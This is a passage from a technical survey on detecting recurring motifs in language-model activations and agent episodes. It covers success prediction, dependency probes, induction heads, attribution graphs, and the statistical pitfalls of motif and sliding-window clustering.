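| Tau2-Bench | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.860 | 0.868 | 0.852 |
| Tau2-Bench | Qwen3-80B | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0.884 |
| Tau2-Bench | GPT-5-mini | 0.919 | 0.917 | 0.891 |
| BFCLv3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.857 | 0.854 | 0.816 |
| BFCLv3 | Qwen3-80B | 0.908 | 0.915 | 0.912 |
| BFCLv3 | GPT-5-mini | 0.913 | 0.948 | 0.942 |
| AgentClinic | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.688 | 0.676 | 0.680 |
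| AgentClinic | Qwen3-80B | 0.792 | 0.782 | 0.744 |
| AgentClinic | GPT-5-mini | 0.768 | 0.735 | 0.688 |

Adding pairs raised the score in three of the nine rows, and by more than 0.01 in only one. Adding runs of up to five lowered it in seven rows. For DeepSeek-V3.2 on Tau2-Bench, the three scores differ by about as much as they varied between repetitions of the test.

The exception is GPT-5-mini on BFCLv3, where pairs raised the score from 0.913 to 0.948. This result covers only 20 tasks. Gill and colleagues also counted all the functions GPT-5-mini called in one turn as a single step, but counted each call by the other two models separately. When they compared the two definitions on some of the other models' tasks, the scores agreed to within 0.01. The difference in definition may therefore not explain the gain, but they did not run this comparison on GPT-5-mini.

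Gill and colleagues also trained a small transformer to predict success across many tasks. It scored 0.906 without information about the order of the steps and 0.814 with it. Shuffling the steps in the version with order information lowered its score only to 0.811, so that version made almost no use of the order.

Order may still matter despite these results. Ten clusters allow 100 possible pairs but 100,000 possible runs of five, and 33 episodes are too few to learn much about most of those runs. The text of an observation can also reveal the order indirectly. For example, a message confirming a refund can only come after the agent has requested one. Order may also shape behaviour without affecting success. In Cho and colleagues' data, knowing the latest activity halved the uncertainty about what the agent would do next. A motif may therefore describe an agent's behaviour well but predict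 its success poorly.

Gill and colleagues found that observations, which are the environment's replies, can predict the outcome without the agent's actions. When they clustered actions and observations separately for DeepSeek-V3.2 on Tau2-Bench, the best classifier reached 0.955 from observations alone and 0.893 from actions alone. Observations also did better in seven of the other eight rows, often by a small margin. When they averaged the vectors instead of clustering them, actions did slightly better in five of the six rows for Tau2-Bench and BFCLv3, but observations still predicted the outcome well. A search over whole steps could therefore find a motif that lies mostly in the environment's replies.

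They also tested transfer to new models and new environments separately. Their transformer scored 0.795 on average when it learned from one model's episodes and predicted another's, compared with about 0.86 when it had trained on the model it was tested on. On a benchmark absent from its training, it did no better than an untrained network. The signals of success thus carried over between models much better than between environments, as the transitions did in Cho and colleagues' automata.

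### Reading dependencies from activations

A series of labels does not show whether one action used the result of another. If an agent looks up a customer and then an order, the second call may contain a customer number from the first, or the calls may be unrelated. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) tests whether a model's activations contain this information.

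They recorded the residual stream of Qwen3-32B during 105 customer-service episodes from τ-bench, an earlier version of Tau2-Bench. They counted a later call as dependent on an earlier one if it contained at least four consecutive characters from the earlier call's result. This gave 286 dependent pairs of calls and 843 independent ones. They then trained a linear probe to distinguish dependent from independent pairs using the activations at the end of each call.

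The probe reached an AUROC of 0.869. Without activations, a classifier using only the positions of the two calls and the length of the episode reached 0.792. Adding tool names raised that to 0.823, and a classifier based on text overlap, tool names and positions reached 0.830. So activations contain more than the order of the calls, but position and episode length alone account for about four fifths of the probe's advantage over guessing.

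The advantage was larger for indirect dependencies, in which one call's result reaches another through calls in between. The probe reached 0.986 on these, compared with 0.823 from position alone. On TaskBench, where a model plans all its calls at once without seeing any results, the activations added no predictive information beyond position. The order of the calls there already reveals most of the dependencies.

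Sun and Kazakov then checked whether the probe was responding to particular values, such as a customer number, or to the structure of the episode. Swapping one identifier in a tool's result for another valid one barely changed the dependencies the probe found, with a standardised effect of 0.06. Replacing a result with an empty one, which forced the agent to change its plan, had an effect of 0.87. A later call would need only 32 of the 120 swapped identifiers, so this test could easily have missed a small effect. They found the same contrast on a second benchmark when they kept the rest of the transcript fixed.

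None of this shows that the agent uses the information to choose its actions. Replacing the activations at an earlier call with those from another episode slightly shifted the probe's reading at a later call, but never changed the agent's next tool call. The state at the end of a call also comes after the call's arguments, so the model may encode the dependency only once it has copied the value.

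A dependency links two steps within an episode. It is not itself a motif, but it could be a better target for a motif search than labels are. Two episodes might use different tools but have the same structure, such as one look-up that supplies two later calls. Searching for matching dependencies could find this similarity and could also separate episodes that have the same labels but pass information between their steps differently.

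### Replies, step length and growing context

Observations complicate any search over an agent's activations because the model does not write them. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REVEAL*, express an agent's episode as two rules:

a(t) ~ model, given H(t)

o(t + 1) ~ environment, given H(t) and a(t)

Each step adds the agent's response, a(t), and the environment's reply, o(t + 1), to the history so far, H(t). The update therefore depends on the environment as well as the agent. If a server returns the same error message ten times, the model's activations may look similar each time it reads the message, even if the model responds differently every time.

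To separate reading from responding, Du and colleagues record activations at four fixed places in each step: the last word of the previous response, the last token before the new response, and the first and last words of the new response. The model reads the feedback between the first two places and writes between the last two. A motif search could compare only the writing parts, which would exclude matches between pieces of feedback, though the feedback would still influence the response through attention.

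Du and colleagues also held the transcript fixed and changed the model that read it. They replayed episodes written by GPT-5.6-sol through Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B-IT and GPT-OSS-20B. For each step, they calculated how the feedback changed the model's state, then measured the cosine similarity between this change and the next one. Episodes with similar successive changes in one model tended to have them in the others. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the correlations between models were 0.68 to 0.95 after the researchers removed differences between tasks.

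The three models did not write these episodes, so the correlations can't reflect their own choices of action. Much of this pattern across steps must come from the transcript, or from a way of reading it that the models share. A motif that also appears when an unrelated model reads the transcript is therefore weak evidence about the agent's own network. The size of the changes agreed much less between models, so it depends more on which model reads the text.

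Activations at these points can still influence what an agent does. Du and colleagues calculated a direction for each model from the differences between successful and failed episodes, then added it to the model's state before every response. With this addition, Qwen completed 35 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 30, and the other two models also improved. The episodes came from the same collection of tasks as the test, so it is unclear whether the benefit would extend to new tasks.

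Steps also vary in length. One action may be a short command and another a long patch, and a result may be one word or a whole file. Recording one state at a fixed place avoids the distortion that averaging causes, but the amount of text between recorded states still varies, so equal distances on the action axis can represent very different amounts of processing. Recording only one layer also means assuming that this layer matters equally at every turn.

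Agent frameworks define a step differently. In most of those that Ma and colleagues studied, a step is one call to the model, but in Agentless, which follows a fixed pipeline, it is a whole stage, such as finding the faulty code. Ma and colleagues therefore avoided comparing the number of turns between the two designs. Episodes can also be too short to search individually for recurring patterns. AutoCodeRover's episodes average six steps, too few for two non-overlapping windows of four steps.

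Finally, the context grows with every step. If an agent runs the same test at step 3 and again at step 30, the activations differ even though the action is the same, so a search that requires close matches may miss the repetition.

The growing record may also help a pattern continue, much as a repetition loop in text strengthens itself. Lee found that after an agent used a tool outside the task's usual set, its next tool was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside the set too. The agent may be continuing a pattern in its context, or it may have reached a part of the work that needs those tools. A researcher could separate these explanations by removing the earlier calls from the transcript and leaving the files and other surroundings unchanged. If the pattern stops, the record was sustaining it. If it continues, the researcher could give the same files and shortened transcript to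 a different model, which would help show whether the pattern belongs to the original model or to the task.

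## What is missed when a computation crosses tokens and layers?

The token, layer, generation and action axes each reduce a model's activations to a single line of points. But a transformer can spread one operation over several tokens and layers, so no single line contains all of it. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a text of the form "A B … A" with "B". *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., Transformer Circuits Thread, 2022) drew attention to these heads and explored the hypothesis that they are the main way language models learn from their context.

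An attention layer contains several heads, each with its own weights for queries, keys and values. Induction needs two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the next token's vector, so the vector at B includes the information that A came before it. In the later layer, the second A produces a query that matches the key at B, and the induction head copies B into the second A's vector, making B the likely next token. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the link between the two heads K-composition, because the earlier head's output becomes part of the later head's key. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that a single layer would not be enough, because B and the second A initially share no information.

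### The mechanism on a small grid

In this example, the text is A B C A, and each vector has three slots, for the token itself, the previous token and the predicted next token. The previous-token head is in layer 1 and the induction head is in layer 2.

| Depth | Token 1 (A) | Token 2 (B) | Token 3 (C) | Token 4 (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | A, –, – | B, –, – | C, –, – | A, –, – |
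| After layer 1 | A, –, – | B, A, – | C, B, – | A, C, – |
| After layer 2 | A, –, – | B, A, – | C, B, – | A, C, B |

The information starts at token 1 before layer 1, moves to token 2 in layer 1, and reaches token 4 in layer 2. Each move changes both the token and the layer, so any row or column of the grid contains at most one of these three cells.

A series along the tokens after layer 1 records that B follows A, but not that a later layer will use this. After layer 2, the series shows the prediction B at the last token without showing which earlier token supplied it. In a series along the layers at the last token, B appears in the final step, again without its source. At token 2, the series along the layers gains the information about A, then doesn't change when the induction head reads it.

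Recording the whole grid doesn't solve the problem if the search still uses an ordinary distance. After layer 1, the vector most like the last one is the first A, because both contain A in their first slot. The head has to attend to B instead, because it compares the first slot of one vector with the second slot of the other:

score = h(4, 1)ᵀ W h(2, 1)

W combines the head's query and key weights and links "this token is A" to "the previous token was A". Euclidean distance compares each slot only with the same slot in the other vector, so it misses this link.

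The gap between the two tokens also varies. B and the second A are two tokens apart here but could be 2,000 apart in a long document, so no fixed window length would match both cases.

If the text continues as A B C A B C A B C, a token series after layer 2 does contain a motif related to induction. The prediction slots are empty in the first copy of A B C and full in the second and third, so the later copies match each other exactly and match the first only partly. But the repetition in the text is enough reason to expect the copies to match.

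### Induction in trained models

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) trained a small model on an artificial copying task. Previous-token heads appeared in the first layer and induction heads in the second, both when the loss dropped, around training step 200.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) followed the same route through Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt mentioned "Aunt Sally" and ended with a second "Aunt", which the model completed with "Sally". Some heads carried information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", where a feature for "last token was Aunt" became active. Other heads then carried "Sally" to the second "Aunt". These heads matched less exactly than in the toy example, since they relied partly on features for names in general and for the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle features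 from the keys at "Sally" in roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, the model predicted common aunt names instead.

The evidence from removing previous-token heads is weaker. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) disabled eight or nine of these heads in each of three open models and tested the models on artificial repeated text. Accuracy fell from 4.05% to zero in Pythia 1B, where disabling random heads did no harm. But the models could barely do the task even with every head intact, and OLMo 1B started at only 1%. In OLMoE, accuracy fell from 4.8% to 0.3%, but disabling random heads caused most of the same drop.

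*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes this in detail for Claude 3.5 Haiku, where induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely. In one poem, a head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because the two words share a vowel sound. Other heads matched words across languages, or the first items of two lists. The copying step was the same as in literal induction, and only the matching differed. A search for repeated tokens would therefore miss many uses of the mechanism.

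Luger and colleagues also describe a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated remark. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied Zambia features to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. The later head tends to connect places that do not belong together, and its attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08 when the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia". Someone who labelled each point in a token series by its word would miss the Zambia features at "a".

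### Measuring change over the whole grid

*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, which predicts from hidden-state movements whether an answer is correct, uses both directions of the grid at once. It defines two differences:

change over time = ‖h(t, l) − h(t − 1, l)‖

change over layers = ‖h(t, l) − h(t, l − 1)‖

The researchers first compared correct and incorrect answers to mathematics problems by Qwen3-0.6B, after stretching or compressing all the answers to the same length. Activations tended to change more in correct answers, both over time and over layers, particularly towards the end. The contrast in change over time appeared in many of the higher layers, but the contrast in change over layers appeared at only a few depths. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no reasoning mode, showed little contrast in either.

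They then combined the two into one score. At each token, they average the change over time across the layers, giving much more weight to layers where the change over layers is large. The score is the mean of these averages over the whole answer. They tested it on five reasoning models and two other models, and compared it with token count, since shorter answers are more often correct. Each pair in the table gives the AUROC of the hidden-state score, then that of the token count.

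| Questions | Qwen3, average of three models | SmolLM3-3B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.82 and 0.83 | 0.68 and 0.77 | 0.64 and 0.69 | 0.54 and 0.67 |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 0.74 and 0.73 | 0.72 and 0.74 | 0.60 and 0.63 | 0.56 and 0.79 |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate science | 0.67 and 0.64 | 0.56 and 0.58 | 0.60 and 0.77 | 0.54 and 0.54 |
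| MMLU-Pro, STEM subjects | 0.79 and 0.75 | 0.65 and 0.72 | 0.53 and 0.73 | 0.56 and 0.72 |
| MMLU-Pro, other subjects | 0.69 and 0.68 | 0.60 and 0.65 | 0.56 and 0.72 | 0.48 and 0.69 |

Counting tokens does about as well as the score on the Qwen3 models and better in all ten comparisons on the other two reasoning models. But the score captures more than length, since it still helped to tell correct from incorrect among MATH-500 answers of similar length by Qwen3-4B.

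The layer direction adds little. When the researchers weighted all layers equally and used only the change over time, the Qwen3 averages fell by 0.01 to 0.06. Giving all the weight to the layer that changed most at each token also hardly changed the results on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond. If the same layer usually changes most, the score in effect follows one row of the grid.

This score measures how far states move between neighbouring cells, not whether a pattern recurs. A motif search could look for recurring patterns by comparing rectangular patches, such as five tokens by five layers. A text of 3,000 tokens in a 28-layer model has about 72,000 such patches and 2.6 billion pairs, far fewer than in Yeh's boiler example. But because the patches have a fixed shape, one that is five tokens wide can contain a whole induction step only if B and the second A are close together.

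### Do agents use more layers in later turns?

The part of the grid that matters may also change during an agent's episode. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (Cui and Luo, 2026) reports that agents use more and deeper layers in later turns. If this is right, recording one fixed layer at every step would capture different stages of processing early and late in the episode.

Cui and Luo had the model Minimax write complete episodes of research, programming and table analysis. They then applied a version of Csordás and colleagues' layer-skipping test to the input of each turn. They skip layer s for every token from position p onwards and measure how much this changes what a later layer l adds to the residual stream:

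E(s, l) = max over p of ‖C(l) − C̃(l)‖ / ‖C(l)‖

C(l) is the later layer's normal addition, and C̃(l) is its addition when layer s is missing. In the first turn of a programming episode processed by Qwen3-30B-Thinking, there were few strong effects, and most were local. By the fourth turn, strong effects connected layers throughout the network.

Cui and Luo take the maximum over positions because an important step may occur at only a few tokens. But the input grows with every turn, and the maximum of more numbers tends to be larger even if nothing else changes. Suppose each position independently has a 0.1% chance of showing a strong effect. The chance of finding at least one is 63% among 1,000 positions and more than 99.9% among 10,000. If the ratio is calculated separately for each token and each turn's input begins with the whole previous input, the maximum can never fall, because later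 tokens cannot change the vectors of earlier ones.

As controls, the researchers repeated the test on two separate sets of episodes and compared Minimax reading its own episodes with Qwen3 reading the same ones. The pattern appeared every time, so it doesn't depend on the choice of episodes or on a model reading its own writing. But the context grew from turn to turn in all the runs, so neither control separates the effect of harder reasoning from that of longer input. A fairer comparison would sample the same number of positions from every turn, or pad a first-turn task with unrelated text to the length of a fourth-turn input.

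Like Csordás and colleagues, they also calculated the cosine between each layer's addition and the residual stream, which doesn't involve taking a maximum. In two Qwen3 models, successive layers switched between amplifying and erasing more often in turn 5 than in turn 1, particularly in the middle and deep layers. This is better evidence that processing changes during an episode, though a longer context could still be the cause.

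Cui and Luo also estimated how deep in the network the output settles. In the Qwen3 models, it settled only 92% to 98% of the way through. These figures are not split by turn, so they can't show that later turns go deeper. Hu and colleagues found similarly late settling in a Qwen 2.5 model working on school mathematics without any agent.

### Recurring subgraphs

A researcher can record which activations influence which, instead of choosing an axis. For one prompt, this gives an attribution graph, and a recurring computation would be a subgraph that appears in the graphs of many prompts. The induction example becomes a short chain from the first A to B to the second A, which stays the same whether the gap is two tokens or 2,000. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) calls the induction head a "canonical transformer circuit motif", where "motif" means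 a pattern of connections, not a stretch of a series.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds such graphs by training a large dictionary of features to imitate a model's feed-forward layers. The nodes are mainly active features, input tokens and possible outputs, and each edge gives the contribution of one node to another. The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had up to 30 million features, and a graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and about 20% of the explained behaviour, but often leaves tens of thousands of edges. Replacing the feed-forward layers of a small 18-layer model with its largest dictionary left the most likely next token unchanged on only half of the test prompts. The researchers correct the dictionary's errors when they study a single prompt, but the corrected graph may still show different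 mechanisms from those the model uses.

The original graphs also missed the crucial part of induction because they held attention fixed. The graph for the "Aunt Sally" prompt showed a strong edge from "Sally" to the answer "Sally" but not why the model attended to the earlier "Sally". Kamath and colleagues added this missing part by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. They also wanted to know which heads carried each edge, but the number of routes through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers. With ten heads and a direct path in every layer, five layers offer 11⁵ = 161,051 routes. They avoided this growth by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. However, effects through the feed-forward layers are then no longer linear, so an edge may hold only for the prompt that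 produced it.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a search for recurring subgraphs. Its method needs only one forward pass and no trained dictionary. It starts from the components that directly support the answer. For each attention head among them, it lists earlier components' contributions to the query-key match, then removes the largest ones until the head's attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions become edges in the graph, and the method repeats these steps for the heads that supplied them. For GPT-2, the graphs averaged about 85 nodes and 154 edges.

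Franco and colleagues traced sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which should end in "Mary". The sentences used two orders of the names and 15 wordings. The researchers compared the graphs' edges with the same overlap measure that Lee applied to agents' tools. GPT-2's graphs fell into two groups by the order of the names, but did not divide clearly by wording, so a structure does recur across different texts. In Pythia-160M, however, the graphs formed many small groups that followed the wording, so much of the recurrence may come from the template.

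The edges also showed that one head in GPT-2 received very different signals in the two groups, although it moved the correct name to the output in both. A list of components would not have shown this difference. The signals marked the answer as the second item in a pair when it was the second name, but were more general cues about structure when it was the first. A language model wrote these descriptions, and 63% of the signals in GPT-2 passed a test of whether the description fitted, compared with 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The method also doesn't trace what caused a feed-forward layer to produce a signal.

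Comparing graphs is quick when every head or feature has a fixed name, because the search only compares lists of edges. But matching by name misses an operation that different heads carry out in different layers, such as literal induction early in the network and looser induction later. Matching graphs by shape alone would detect it, but finding the largest shared subgraph is computationally hard in general.

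Simplifying the graphs creates other problems. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces an image generator, merges each feature's nodes across positions because the raw graphs typically have around 10,000 nodes. If a feature contributes +5 at one position and −5 at another, the merged edge is zero. For induction, merging positions would also remove the distinction between the first A and the second.

The pruning method also affects the graph. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) used different pruning methods for two similar sentences and obtained a graph with six components for "The princess lost her crown" and one with 160 for "The prince lost his crown". Two such graphs could share few edges even if the model processed both sentences in much the same way.

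Subgraphs that recur may still reflect particular words. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that graphs for concepts such as toxicity and sentiment differed between prompts at the edges but shared a core of features. The most predictive features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as random ones. For toxicity and sentiment, the core consisted largely of features tied to specific words. Reasoning had a weaker core.

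The resources needed to build these graphs limit how many texts a search can cover. *Attention as a Routing Graph* (2026) therefore proposes a rougher graph, built from the attention in a single run. It checks this graph by disabling the selected connections and comparing the effect with that of disabling random ones. Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed the larger graphs, has moved away from fully decomposing models towards work that can help safety within 6 to 18 months, as Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026).

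Graphs can also be combined with a time axis. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds one attribution graph for each step of a model's written reasoning and condenses the graph's structure into a fixed list of numbers. A classifier uses this list to predict whether the step is correct. The lists, in step order, form a series along the generation axis, and each point summarises connections across tokens and layers. A motif search could run on this series, but different graphs can have the same summary.

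## How can a real motif be told from an artefact?

Every motif search returns a best match, even on random noise. In *Time series joins, motifs, discords and shapelets*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2017) call the matrix profile exact, with no false positives, but they mean only that it finds each window's true nearest neighbour. *Probabilistic K-mean with local alignment for clustering and motif discovery* (2018) argues that motif tools are not statistical and do not estimate how noisy a motif is. In its simulations, the matrix profile found both motifs in 20 short curves with little noise, but with longer, noisier curves it missed one motif and added many false occurrences to the other.

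### Trivial matches

A window's closest trivial matches are usually the windows one step to either side. In the series 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, for example, (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 4) become identical after z-normalisation. Searches therefore ignore matches within an exclusion zone around each window.

The width of the zone varies. Yeh and colleagues ignore matches between windows within m/2 steps of each other, while STUMPY, a Python library for matrix profiles, uses m/4 by default. With m = 8, windows that start three steps apart can still match under STUMPY's default, although they share five of their eight values.

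Even an exclusion zone as wide as the window can be too narrow for a smooth series. If the correlation between two values falls by a tenth with every step between them, it is still 0.43 after eight steps and reaches 0.1 only after about 22. On the token axis, shared context can link vectors hundreds of tokens apart, so matches between different documents are safer than matches within one.

### Clusters that barely depend on the data

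Overlap causes a worse problem when a researcher clusters the windows. The usual method takes all the overlapping windows of one series and sorts them into k groups with k-means. The average of each group, called its centre, is then treated as a typical pattern of the series. According to *A Review of Subsequence Time Series Clustering* (Zolhavarieh, Aghabozorgi and Teh, 2014), the method dates from 1998 and the main objection to it from 2003.

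Keogh and Lin objected after finding that the cluster centres were essentially independent of the data. They clustered each of several series many times from random starting points. On average, the centres from two runs on the same series differed about as much as those from two different series. According to *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* (2020), someone could substitute the centres of a random walk for those of a dataset and nobody would notice.

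This happens because the average window of a long series must be almost flat. Nearly every value appears once as the first value of a window, once as the second, and so on, so each position has almost the same average. For the short series 0, 2, 0, 5, 1, 3, 1, 7, adding two zeros at each end makes the average window exactly flat. There are then ten windows of length 3, and the values at each position add up to 19, so the average window is (1.9, 1.9, 1.9).

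The centres, weighted by group size, must average to this flat line. Suppose the average window is (1, 1, 1) and a quarter of the windows form a group with the centre (0, 4, 0). The other windows must then average (1.33, 0, 1.33), with a dip that balances the peak whether or not anything in the data produces dips.

In *On the clustering behavior of sliding windows*, Alexeev, Luo and colleagues (2025) worked out what the centres look like in different cases. They proved most of their results for spectral clustering, which simplifies the data before applying k-means and in practice gives centres very similar to those from k-means alone.

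When the windows are short compared with the series, the cluster centres are nearly flat. Alexeev and colleagues clustered 100-day windows from about 42 years of Apple's share price, on a logarithmic scale, and all ten centres were almost horizontal lines. The centres showed where the price tended to lie but not how it moved. For a random walk, the centres are proven to be flat when the window is much shorter than the cube root of the series length. That root is about 22 for 10,000 steps, so the Apple centres were flat even though their windows were well outside the range the proof covers.

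If the series nearly repeats with a period equal to the window length, the k-means cluster centres become sine waves. Keogh and Lin saw this in a series made by joining artificial curves of three shapes, none of them a sine wave. Alexeev and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 curves of 128 points each. The windows were in effect noisy, shifted copies of one pattern, and because every shift was present, nothing in the data favoured one over another. Idé (2006), in *Theoretical basis for subsequence time-series clustering*, had already derived the sine waves under fairly general conditions.

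Long windows produce groups that are simply intervals of time. In a random walk whose steps have a variance of 1,

expected squared distance between windows i and j = m · |i − j|

The distance between two windows depends on how far apart they start, so the best expected division into three groups is the beginning, middle and end. Alexeev and colleagues could predict this division without looking at the data.

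When thousands of coordinates in a vector wander independently, their chance fluctuations largely cancel, so even single points should group into intervals. Finding that a network's layers fall into early, middle and late groups is therefore weak evidence of separate stages. The copying experiments on vision transformers provide better evidence because they change the network.

The constraint applies only to overlapping windows. Clustering single token vectors, or one vector per step of an agent's episode, uses each vector once and does not force the average into any particular shape.

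### What motif search avoids

Motif search doesn't average windows into centres, so its patterns don't have to balance one another. Its exclusion zone removes pairs of overlapping windows, and it can leave most of the series unmatched. Keogh and Lin themselves proposed a clustering method that starts from motifs.

Rakthanmanon, Keogh and colleagues argue in *Time Series Epenthesis* that any valid method must be able to ignore some of the data. In recordings of sign language, for example, the hands also make meaningless movements between signs. The researchers illustrated the problem with a sentence containing three spellings each of "David" and "Peter". They removed the spaces and clustered every run of five letters. One cluster contained "David", "Davud" and "Dovid", but another contained the fragments "nofpe", "nedpe" and "andpe".

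Their own method keeps a pattern only if it shortens the total description of the data, which includes the pattern itself and a pointer to each occurrence. It keeps the two names and rejects a three-letter pattern that occurs twice, because the pointers would add more length than they save. *Useful Clustering Outcomes from Meaningful Time Series Clustering* (Chen, 2007) still uses clustering but confines it to the region that the series visits. On 12 datasets, the resulting cluster centres differed between series and resembled the series they came from.

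Smooth series can still produce false motifs. Denton shows in *Density-based Clustering of Time Series Subsequences* that normalisation makes some shapes much more common than others even in random data. Suppose a series moves up or down by one at every step and keeps its direction with probability 0.9. An eight-value window has seven moves, and the last six all keep the first one's direction with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%. If each direction were decided by a coin flip, the probability would be 1.6%. Windows that rise at every step are identical after z-normalisation, so a search finds perfect matches throughout the series even though there is no repeated process.

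Denton compares how often each shape occurs with how often it occurs in equally persistent random walks. The same comparison would suit single coordinates of the residual stream, which tend to change smoothly from layer to layer. Normalising less would also help, because two rising windows at different levels would then no longer match.

### How many matches to expect by chance

For a series of n points, let K = n − 2m + 1. The number of non-overlapping pairs of windows is

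K(K + 1) / 2

With windows of length m = 8, an 80-layer series has 2,145 pairs of non-overlapping windows, and a 10,000-token series has 49,855,105. If one unrelated pair in a million is close enough to count as a match, the layer series should produce about 0.002 false matches and the token series about 50. To expect only 0.05 false matches, the researcher would need a threshold that lets through about one unrelated pair in 43,000 for the layers and one in a billion for the tokens.

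These are rough guides because the pairs are not independent. If windows i and j match by chance, windows i + 1 and j + 1 probably match too, so 50 false matches might come from only five or ten places. The rate may also vary along the text.

A single layer series has few pairs of windows to compare, so it produces few false matches, but it is also unlikely to reveal a real motif. Pooling series from many tokens or texts makes real motifs easier to detect, but it also increases the number of comparisons. The layer series of 1,000 tokens contain about 2.7 billion pairs of windows from different series. If each pair has a one-in-a-million chance of matching falsely, we should expect about 2,700 false matches. Some of the pairs compare the same layers at two tokens. A match between layers 10 to 17 at both tokens, for example, shows that those layers process the two tokens similarly, but it is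 no evidence that other layers repeat that processing.

It is better to search one set of texts and test the result on another. If layers 10 to 17 resemble layers 40 to 47 in the first set, the researcher can check only that pair in the second, using as many texts as necessary. Tokens from one text share much of their context, so the number of texts matters more than the number of tokens.

Surrogate series make it possible to test the match without assuming a rate. The researcher creates B artificial series, runs the same search on each, and counts how many contain a match at least as close as the best real one:

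p = (1 + number of surrogates with an equal or closer match) / (B + 1)

If the real match beats all 99 surrogates, p is 0.01. Each search covers all the pairs, so this single test already accounts for the number of comparisons and their dependence.

Testing each pair separately would be much harder. *Higher-Order Functional Networks from Event Time Series* (2025) notes that B surrogates cannot give a p-value below 1/(B + 1), so reaching a p-value of one in a billion would take about a billion surrogates. Z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a result lies from the surrogate average, avoid that limit but assume a bell-shaped distribution, which made them less accurate on longer patterns.

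### A suitable null for each axis

These tests are only as reliable as the null, the comparison that lacks the structure being tested, and for activations each axis needs its own null. *Ranking and significance of variable-length similarity-based time series motifs* (2015) notes that significance tests are much less developed for motifs defined by similarity than for those defined by frequency.

| Axis | Null | What it preserves | What it destroys |
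|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Vectors shuffled within short blocks | Slow drift and subject matter | Smoothness and exact order |
| Token | Stationary surrogate | Average and smoothness | Drift and exact sequences |
| Layer | Untrained network | Architecture and residual addition | Everything learned in training |
| Layer | Trained layers in a new order | Each layer's weights | The learned sequence of layers |
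| Generation | New continuations from the same point | Model, prompt and text so far | The particular tokens that followed |
| Action | Another model in the same environment | Tools, tasks and framework | The original model's habits |

When tokens are the time axis, shuffling the whole series is too weak a null model, because almost any text has more order than its shuffled version. *Motifs in temporal hypergraphs* (2026) makes a similar point about records of timed events, where a full shuffle destroys the clustering of related events. Its null model shuffles only within coarse time windows, about as wide as the motif. The same method applied to tokens would keep each vector near its original place in the text.

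Even a local shuffle removes smoothness, so a smooth series can appear to contain a motif when compared with its shuffled copy, even if it has none. A stationary surrogate preserves smoothness. One way to make it is to express the series as a sum of waves, then shift each wave's starting point at random while keeping its strength, using the same shifts for every coordinate. But Lubana and colleagues found that real activations drift with position, and drift alone could distinguish them from this surrogate. Building a separate surrogate for each stretch of, say, 1,000 tokens would preserve the smoothness and most of the drift.

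None of these nulls contains the text's repeated phrases. Running the search on the token vectors before the first layer will find them. Any motifs that the phrases don't explain can then be tested on passages that involve the same operation but use different words.

When layers count as time, an untrained network shows how much similarity the architecture creates. It should match the trained network's depth, normalisation and spread of initial weights, though its updates may still be smaller or larger. Reordering the trained layers is a closer comparison. The simplest version shuffles the recorded updates and adds them up again, which leaves the final vector unchanged. A motif that depends on the order of the layers should disappear, while similarity due to general growth should remain. Running the network with its layers reordered also changes each layer's input, so any difference could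 come from states that don't occur in normal use.

When the time axis follows the generated text, a motif can repeat by accident of sampling. Suppose a model checks its answer in sentence 10 and again in sentence 30. The researcher can cut the text after sentence 10 and sample 200 new continuations at the same temperature. The original repetition was probably an accident if only three continuations contain another check, but it is typical of this model and prompt if 120 do. To test whether the first check makes the second more likely, the researcher can replace sentence 10 with a neutral sentence and sample another 200 continuations. A similar count would mean that the checks recur independently of each other.

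When the time series is a model's sequence of actions, giving another model the same tasks, tools and framework can help show which patterns come from the environment. If both models repeat a pattern, it may come from the environment or from habits they share, and testing a third model from a different developer would help distinguish the two. If only one model repeats it, the pattern probably depends on that model, provided that both had enough episodes to show it.

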